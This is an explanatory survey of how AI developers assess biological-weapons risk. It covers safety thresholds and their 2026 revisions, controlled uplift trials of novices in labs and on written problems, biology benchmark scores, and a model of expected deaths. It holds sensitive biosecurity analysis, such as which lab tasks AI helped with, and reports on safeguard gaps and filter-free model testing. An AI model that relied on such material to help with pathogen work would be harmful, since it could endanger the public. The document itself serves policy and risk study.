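Real models have produced similarly mixed results. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that biological risk had entered a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

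In such cases, Anthropic applies the safeguards anyway. It now adds protections unless the evidence shows that the model lacks the dangerous ability, rather than waiting for evidence that the model is dangerous. The argument for this is that leaving a dangerous model unprotected could kill many people, while protecting a harmless one takes some engineering work and makes the model wrongly refuse some legitimate researchers.

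Anthropic first applied the rule to a released model in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. At the time, its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which became stricter as models became more capable. The company had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds, but it could no longer rule this out, so it activated ASL-3. The ASL-3 protections include automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for vetted users, and tighter security against theft. Anthropic later judged that it had been able to adopt them on its own at a reasonable cost.

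OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was activating the safeguards as a precaution.

Google sets an "alert threshold" below each CCL to warn staff that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. When a model sets off the alert, staff examine how close it is to the CCL and prepare a response. This provides a safety margin, which the critic of OpenAI's framework said that framework lacked. The critic argued that a safety test should establish an upper bound on a model's abilities as well as a lower one, and that a developer can estimate the upper bound by adding an allowance for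 abilities the tests failed to draw out. The size of that allowance is hard to choose. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold margin for growth in the scale of training, but in 2024 Anthropic reported that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques.

The rule works well when the required safeguards are practical, as they were for ASL-3, but it is much harder to follow when it requires stopping work.

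Astra was the first model for which OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. When a threshold requires a stricter response, a company loses more by admitting such doubt, so it has a stronger incentive to find that a model falls short of the threshold.

The rule also does little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened the case. A company can justify filters on its own product by saying "we can't be sure", but this is a much weaker argument for a law that binds its competitors.

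### Anthropic's findings in August 2026

By mid-2026 Anthropic had reached a firmer conclusion about non-novel weapons. According to the news site gentic.news, the company judged that its model Claude Mythos 5 met the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons. It introduced protective measures in response to both.

In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of its models and safeguards, Anthropic considered novel chemical and biological weapons separately from existing ones. According to a Benzinga article carried by Webull, the company again stopped short of saying that its models could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon. It rated the risk from both kinds of weapon as low, but with substantial uncertainty about novel ones.

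A model can cross a threshold and still receive a low risk rating, because the rating describes the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. The rating is therefore only as reliable as the safeguards, and Anthropic disclosed a serious gap in them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters against biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

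Anthropic gave its next release, Claude Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, explaining that it held its judgement of the newer model "with some uncertainty".

The article on gentic.news argues that this kind of threshold is biased towards "not crossed", because a developer needs strong evidence to declare a crossing and rarely has it. It proposes intermediate warning levels that would call for action on weaker evidence. Anthropic's conduct partly answers the objection, since the company added protections against novel weapons without finding that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. But it did so voluntarily, and a written warning level would require the same response.

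### The 2026 redesign and its critics

In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic called the document "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that language. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For chemical and biological weapons, it promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It wants stronger security for models that could help create novel weapons, but now only recommends this to the industry.

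Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: unclear test results had weakened the public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company would find the strictest safeguards very hard to put in place. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It could have kept its old structure and made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

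Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report another reason that Anthropic gave. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Williams and Freund note that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Under the new policy, the company starts from a lower level of protection and raises it if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

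Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable as they studied the changes. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave promises in place that it won't keep, and they value the new risk reports. They still believe dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without becoming more open in return. Anthropic still judges its own progress in most cases. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that leaves the decision entirely to the company.

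Anthropic has also changed its higher weapons threshold. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially improve the ability of moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons. The current threshold covers only models that can stand in for a world-leading specialist. If the invented model above saved a state's weapons scientists 30 per cent of their time, Anthropic might have counted that as a substantial improvement in 2025, but it would not meet the current threshold. Anthropic last revised the threshold in May 2026, two weeks before it released Mythos 5, and said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

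Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), considers the replacement of scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that route. He no longer expects any leading company to apply its thresholds literally. He expects a company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed it even if the model technically falls short. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have so far seemed good. But he would like companies to honour a threshold even when they believe a particular case shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will easily find reasons for an exception.

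## Controlled trials of biological uplift

When Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their biological safeguards in 2025, neither company knew how much its models would help a novice. The most direct way to find out is an uplift trial, in which researchers give an AI model to some people but not others and compare how well the two groups do the same work. Novices with AI have done much better on written biology problems than those without it. In the largest laboratory trial, however, few novices in either group finished the work, and the completion rates were about the same.

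### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the threat actor of concern and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use AI and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. If people chose their own group, the more motivated or technically able ones might all pick AI, and researchers couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the AI or the people using it. Random assignment tends to even out motivation and skill between the groups.

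Participants do a harmless task that calls for skills similar to those needed to make a weapon. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the requirements for such a task. Above all, it has to be safe even when a beginner gets it wrong. It should also resemble something an attacker would have to do, and be hard enough that almost nobody in the control group can finish it. People should be able to attempt parts of it separately, and researchers should use instruments, rather than an observer's impression, to determine who has succeeded.

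Task difficulty is the hardest of these to get right. If most of the control group succeeds, AI can't raise the success rate by much, and if almost nobody in either group succeeds, there are too few successes to compare the groups.

Before the trial starts, the researchers register a primary outcome, the measure they will use to answer the main question. If a trial measured twenty unrelated outcomes and AI affected none of them, on average one would still look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Naming the outcome in advance prevents the researchers from picking the most striking result afterwards.

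Researchers can express uplift as a difference or as a ratio. Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed with the internet and 15 of 100 succeed with AI. The difference is 5 percentage points, which means 5 more people succeed out of every 100. The ratio is 1.5, which means a person with AI is 1.5 times as likely to succeed.

Some studies report an odds ratio instead. Odds are successes divided by failures. In this example they are 10 to 90 and 15 to 85, so the odds ratio is about 1.6. The odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio when success is rare, and the gap grows as success becomes more common.

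Chance also affects who succeeds, so researchers give a 95 per cent interval around each estimate, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. They also calculate the trial's power, the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size.

### The Active Site trial

The largest trial in a physical laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and 76 to use only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February.

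All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. For the internet group, the organisers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI answers in search engines. They also blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask anyone outside for help.

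The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of genetic material. Together they modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome was completing the core workflow, which consisted of the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked in 39 four-hour sessions.

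The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers amended their plan several times. For example, they switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers and lowered the pass mark for the virus task because participants had received too little material to reach it. They made these changes before they learned who was in which group, so they could not have chosen them to favour either one.

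Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core workflow, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five separate tasks.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
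| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people in the trial finished the core workflow, so small chance differences could have reversed the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8 per cent, or 1.18 times the other group's.

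The P value for the primary outcome was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that AI made no difference.

The data fit any ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might cut a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter or multiply it by more than two and a half. The interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the AI group. The trial therefore cannot rule out an increase of 6.9 points over the internet group's 6.6 per cent, which would roughly double the share of novices who succeed.

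The organisers had expected far more people to finish. They sized the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent would succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Five people in the internet group finished, so about 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rates they saw, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing (about 12 per cent of the AI group) and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling (about 17 per cent). The primary result is therefore fair evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

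The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It treats the effects of AI on different tasks as related, so results from tasks that many people completed help to estimate the effect on tasks that few completed. It also accounts for differences in participants' ability. By this estimate, AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that it helps at all is about 85 per cent.

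For the core workflow, the estimated ratio of completion rates is 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6 per cent of the internet group finished, about 9 novices in 100 would finish with AI, or about 15 at the top of the range.

This pooled estimate is probably the most useful number from the trial, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. They compared four versions of the statistical model and kept the one that best predicted results left out of the calculation. The other three gave similar overall estimates but differed on individual tasks. Pooling also assumes that the benefit in one task helps predict the benefit in another. If AI is good at explaining how to grow cells but bad at choosing pieces of DNA, success with the cells will make the estimate for the whole workflow too high.

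The clearest sign of uplift came from growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). However, excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives, because different sorts of people may have left each group. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, arguing that each task measures a distinct skill. But even if AI had no effect on any task, four independent tests would produce at least one significant result nearly one time in five.

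Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had more people than the control group complete each step in all but one case. These results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A group that starts more tasks will therefore tend to lead at every later step as well. The results do suggest that AI helped novices get started.

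Many experts had expected a stronger effect. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's predictions.

### The Los Alamos pilot

The other public laboratory trial is much smaller. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Over three days, each tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, a common procedure in biological research.

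On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, at least three of the four successes would occur in the AI group by chance about a quarter of the time. The pilot is therefore only weak evidence of uplift.

Participants who failed could try again, and the paper gives final totals of four out of five in the AI group and three out of five in the internet group. The second total doesn't fit the text, which mentions only one additional success in the internet group, implying a total of two. Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell what the AI contributed.

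The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. They first tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, but participants found it distracting, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model did not have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed some participants down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift trials should aim for detailed description instead of statistical power, because people vary so much in aptitude and motivation. That is sensible for a trial with ten participants, but description alone can't show whether AI raises a novice's chance of success from 5 to 10 per cent. A developer deciding on safeguards would want to know about a change of that size.

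### Novices with written problems

The evidence for uplift is much stronger for tasks done at a computer. Researchers from Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

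That figure is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, so the ratio of accuracies is about three and a half and the difference is about 12 percentage points. The effect is still large, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1, but novices with AI got most of the answers wrong.

On a set of questions about human pathogens, novices scored 41 per cent with AI and 10 per cent without, while experts without AI scored 31 per cent. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without, while experts without AI scored 22 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. On the fourth, molecular biology, experts scored 33 per cent and novices with AI scored 25 per cent.

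The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49 per cent, nearly twice the novices' score. The clearest exception was a general test called Humanity's Last Exam, on which novices with AI scored 28 per cent and the best model 21 per cent. Some participants had found questions from that test posted in full online, so this result is hard to interpret.

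One of the eight sets, a long virology problem, showed no uplift. Novices with AI scored 53 per cent and those without it scored 58 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant a scientific paper containing the central method. If so, AI helps novices largely by finding and explaining the right source, and adds much less for someone who already has it. The comparison is also flawed because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to answer.

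The study has a weaker design than the Active Site trial. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between AI and the internet in a fixed order. Another 47, who had a technical background and could program, did the coding and longer design problems, usually one problem each. Testing the same ten people with and without AI accounts for differences in their ability, but ten is a small sample for generalising about novices. Some participants had tested AI models before, so they may have used them better than most beginners would.

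### From the early studies to developers' own trials

The first controlled studies, from 2024, also dealt with written work. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild gain in accuracy over the internet alone, and the gain was not statistically significant. In a RAND exercise, the attack plans of teams with AI showed no statistically significant gain in viability over those of teams without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, describes both studies. These results come from a much weaker generation of models, so they are not grounds for reassurance about current ones.

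Anthropic began to see larger effects in 2025, when novices in its internal trials wrote notably better plans for acquiring biological weapons with help from Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. The Claude 4 results contributed to the company's decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues note that such trials typically had only eight to ten participants.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a demanding virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Six participants worked with the internet only, ten with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve with a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards.

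The Mythos Preview group made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group, and its plans were significantly better than those of the internet group. But nobody wrote a complete plan, and the best one contained two critical errors. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. When Mythos Preview wrote plans alone, with additional software tools, it averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists seem to have added little.

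In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than people using Opus 4.6. The difference may reflect the schedule rather than the model, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. It could also be chance, since each group had only ten people. Both possibilities are reasons not to read much into how models rank in trials of this size.

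Anthropic ran another exercise with Mythos Preview in which ten biologists tried to plan a catastrophe. Expert graders judged that no plan was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to work. The exercise had no internet-only group, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published with the model in September 2026, reports no comparison with an internet-only group either. Its main group exercise had a beneficial goal, with five teams planning how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team included someone skilled at using AI. For biological expertise, two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

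This suggests that AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge in written planning. But since every team had AI, the exercise can't show how large the gap would have been without it. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but such impressions are a poor substitute for a control group. In the Active Site trial, people without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to think it less helpful.

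Developers also have less reason to run full trials as their models improve. Anthropic writes that it may omit them for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. The company already applies safeguards as though its models could help novices with known weapons, so another trial of whether they can would rarely affect a release. This is reasonable for the company, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence about the newest models. When Chan and colleagues reviewed laboratory uplift in September 2026, they still relied on the Active Site trial, which tested models from mid-2025.

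### Why written and laboratory results diverge

The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Someone can read an accurate description of healthy cells and still not recognise them under a microscope. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what a technique looks like.

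Yet the results by task don't fully fit this explanation. The organisers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies so much on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet group managed it. AI seemed to help most with that task. The AI group did worse than the internet group only in assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty is in planning. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

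Part of the problem in 2025 was therefore bad advice, which better models could fix even if novices' manual skills stayed the same. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis which argues that experts have overstated the tacit-knowledge barrier and that current models can guide a user accurately through a procedure of this kind. The analysis does not establish by experiment whether a novice could carry out the procedure, even with accurate guidance.

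Novices also don't get as much help from the models as they could. In the written study, they often did worse than the AI they were using, and those who deferred to it more tended to do better. In the laboratory study, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. But people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully, so encouraging them to use it more might not have helped.

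An expert can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, while a beginner may not know that anything is wrong. In the written study, participants with AI were right only about 45 per cent of the time even when they were completely certain of an answer. An error that loses one mark in a test can ruin weeks of laboratory work if it leads someone to choose the wrong material.

Laboratory work also requires success at every stage. If a novice has a 50 per cent chance at each of two steps and a 10 per cent chance at the third, the chance of completing all three is 2.5 per cent. If AI raised the first two chances to 75 per cent but not the third, the overall chance would more than double, to 5.6 per cent. In two groups of 77 people, this would mean about two completions without AI and four with it, and no statistical test could distinguish that difference from luck. Some of the apparent gap between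 written and laboratory results may therefore reflect uplift that the laboratory trials were too small to detect.

The two kinds of study also measure different things, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing their estimates directly. A ratio of 4 on exam questions and 1.4 on laboratory tasks does not mean that AI is about three times as useful for exam questions as for laboratory tasks.

It is also uncertain how either result would apply to a real attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask participants to carry out the steps as one continuous project. It also chose a virus that is easier to produce than many others. Real attackers would face more obstacles, so fewer would succeed than in the trial. But the effect of AI could be larger or smaller than in the trial. It could be larger because obtaining materials and setting up a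 laboratory involve a lot of planning, and AI might help more with planning than it did with laboratory work.

Finally, the models were out of date by the time the results appeared. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out on the 28th day of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th, and the paper came out six months after the last session. Novices who have used AI every day for years may also get more out of the same model than the participants did in 2025.

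### What trials can and cannot settle

A co-author of the Active Site trial wrote in an essay for METR that the trial had settled an old argument about how much novices can do without AI. If a later trial finds that AI raises success by, say, 15 percentage points, people will have a baseline for judging how serious that is.

However, the trial tested only one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The co-author expects trials of expert teams working on new weapons to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work has never been done before, and the research needs closer oversight. The co-author wants researchers to start piloting such trials now.

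Even for novices, a trial measures a combination of what the model can do and how well people use it. If the participants are slow to learn, or if someone later builds better software around the model, the trial will have underestimated the danger. The essay for METR therefore treats trials as the most informative of several kinds of evidence but leaves open whether they overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world.

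A laboratory trial takes months, but a developer may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Quick written tests can no longer replace a trial, because models now beat experts on most of them. The co-author proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check what scores on the quick tests mean.

The Active Site trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work, and few teams have the experience to run another. These are bigger obstacles than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading set of written biology questions. Adding another model costs little once the participants are in the laboratory.

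The proposal depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the company can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The developer of an open-weight model cannot tighten the safeguards on copies that people have already downloaded.

The co-author also advises developers not to wait for a trial before building safeguards. The filters that block help with weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that started only after a worrying result would have to delay its model or release it without them. Starting early also gives a company time to find legitimate scientific questions that the filters block by mistake.

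## From biological capability to expected harm

A model that makes people better at laboratory work raises the risk of a mass-casualty attack only if several other conditions hold. Someone has to want to kill on that scale, and the model has to help them instead of refusing, in a way that addresses whatever was stopping them. Other defences, such as police work and public health measures, then have to fail.

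### How the conditions combine

An attacker needs knowledge, practical skill, materials and equipment, money and organisation, and has to avoid discovery. A better explanation of the science might greatly help someone who lacks only the knowledge, but it doesn't help someone who already understands the science and can't get the equipment. A developer therefore can't tell from the quality of a model's answers how much the model adds to the risk.

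Because every condition has to hold, their probabilities multiply. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, applies this to a single scenario, in which one person or a very small group makes a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates six quantities:

- N, the number of people in a group, such as biologists with PhDs;
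- L, the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
- O, the share of those who could also carry out the rest of the plan without anyone stopping them;
- R, the share who would try in a given year;
- E, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people;
- D, the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

Expected deaths per year are N × L × O × R × E × D, added up over three groups of people.

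Righetti estimates that, without further help from AI, the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.15 per cent and expected deaths are about 2,000. If AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make the virus, and helped them write attack plans that experts judge satisfactory, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance would rise to about 1 per cent and expected deaths to 14,000, before any new safeguards. In the Active Site trial, however, novices with mid-2025 AI models finished the core tasks no more often than novices without them.

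Each condition also limits the effect of the others. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises, from 1 to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 if only the share willing to try rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. Righetti thinks it plausible that more people would try if the methods were easier, but no test of a model can measure that effect.

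### What biology benchmarks measure

Most of the evidence about models themselves comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. Its designers left out explicitly hazardous material. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on the test.

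Each question offers between four and ten statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it includes every correct statement and no others. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000. This strict marking partly explains why even experts score low.

Models have since scored well above the experts on several such tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own, Beam. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers a hosted model that OpenAI released to a limited group in June.

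| Test | Subject | Experts | Best open-weight model, November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 21% | 56% (GLM-5.2) | About 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | 59% (Kimi K3) | 60% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous viruses | 31% | 61% (Beam) | Above every tested expert |
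| World-Class Biology | Knowledge that few specialists have | 14% | 48% (Kimi K3) | 68% |

The two columns of model scores are not strictly comparable. Reflection, for example, used only the 107 virology test questions without images, out of 279. But such differences are far too small to explain the gap between models and experts. On the pathogen test, even the weakest of the 13 open-weight models scored 48 per cent.

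These scores measure a model's knowledge, but not whether a beginner could follow its advice through weeks of laboratory work or whether the model would help at all. They may also understate what a model can do, because Reflection marked refusals as wrong on three of the four tests and gave the models no tools. Zhang and colleagues add that a single question and answer probably understates how much a long conversation could help someone.

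*BioTIER* (2026) distinguishes between tests of knowledge, tests of multi-step work such as programming a laboratory robot, and tests of whether a model refuses. Uplift trials come closer to real use, but *BioTIER* describes them as too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the model alone.

### When a benchmark stops informing decisions

Developers mainly used the virology test to find out whether a model knew more than experts, and for leading models they now know the answer before they run it. The test is not saturated in the usual sense of models scoring close to the maximum, because the best open-weight model still gets more than 40 per cent of the questions wrong.

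A test can inform a decision only if some possible result would change that decision. Suppose a company adds safeguards to any model that scores above the experts' 21 per cent. Its next model would get the same safeguards whether it scored 50 or 90 per cent. A score of 90 probably indicates a more useful assistant, but nobody has established how much more a person could accomplish with it, so the company has no good reason to set a second threshold at 60 per cent rather than 80.

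A low score would still be useful. If a small model scores well below the experts, its developer has evidence, gained with little effort, that the model lacks the knowledge that would cause concern. Developers of the most capable models no longer expect such low scores.

Making the questions harder has delayed high scores only briefly. SecureBio describes World-Class Biology as a test of knowledge held by only a handful of specialists, yet GPT-5.6 Sol answered 68 per cent of the questions correctly, about nine percentage points more than OpenAI's previous flagship.

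Companies have responded by changing what they assess. Anthropic already assumes that several of its models can help novices with known weapons, so its newer tests examine whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers, as MCNAIR explains in a review of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Reflection's Beam came first on the pathogen test, but the company rated its effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model adds no material risk relative to comparable open-weight models. Three of those models had scored about as well as Beam or better on virology.

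### Novices or trained people

If knowledge tests can no longer distinguish between leading models, researchers have to study what people do with the models, and they disagree about which people to study.

One reason to focus on novices is that there are far more of them. Righetti counts about 20 million people with science or engineering degrees and 150,000 with PhDs in laboratory biology. AI may also make more difference to novices. Righetti cites an assessment in which novices have at most a 5 per cent chance of making a pandemic virus and highly skilled individuals have a 55 to 75 per cent chance. If that is right, many highly skilled people could make one without AI.

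Those who favour studying trained people rather than novices argue that experts benefit first because they can judge a model's answers. By the time novices succeed in a trial, trained people may have had dangerous help for a year or more. Past attackers also had training. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo put members with graduate degrees in charge of its biological weapons programme, and US investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

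There is some evidence that models already help experts. SecureBio's scientists found that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards gave "meaningful expert uplift" on work with both peaceful and harmful uses, though a person still had to supply judgement. This was their own assessment, without a control group. The public laboratory trials described earlier tested only novices. Experts differ so much that randomly assigned groups would have to be large, but researchers could instead compare each expert's results on two similar tasks, one done with AI and one without.

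Righetti's estimates show how much the result depends on the assumptions. In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for the baseline and the second is for the scenario in which AI helps with both laboratory work and planning. The last row is the product of the others.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
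| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could carry out the rest of the plan | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share of expected attacks | 74% → 21% | 19% → 60% | 6% → 18% |

Most of the baseline risk comes from the small group of PhDs. In the AI scenario, it comes mainly from the graduates, who have some scientific training but no special skill in laboratory biology. They are close to what OpenAI and Anthropic mean by people with a basic technical background, so these figures support the companies' choice to focus on that group.

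But the scenario assumes a large gain for graduates. If AI doubled the success rate of PhDs and helped no one else, the yearly risk would still rise by about three quarters, and a trial with novices would show no effect. A developer who wants an early warning therefore has reason to test trained people as well, even if novices eventually account for more of the risk.

The result also depends on how many people in each group want to attack, and Righetti lists this among the points with the weakest evidence. The table assumes that a PhD biologist is ten times as likely as a science graduate to attempt an attack. If the two were equally likely, PhDs would account for about 22 per cent of the baseline risk instead of 74.

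### Biological design models

The argument so far concerns general-purpose models, which mostly explain existing knowledge. Biological design models learn from data such as protein or genetic sequences, and scientists use them to propose new sequences, for instance to find medicines. The worry is that someone could use them to design a more dangerous pathogen.

A good laboratory assistant increases the number of people who can make a known virus, while a design model could make the resulting epidemic worse. Righetti adds a scenario in which AI or other tools also help to find a virus that experts consider comparable to the COVID-19 virus. In it, the number of capable people stays the same and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1.05 to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000.

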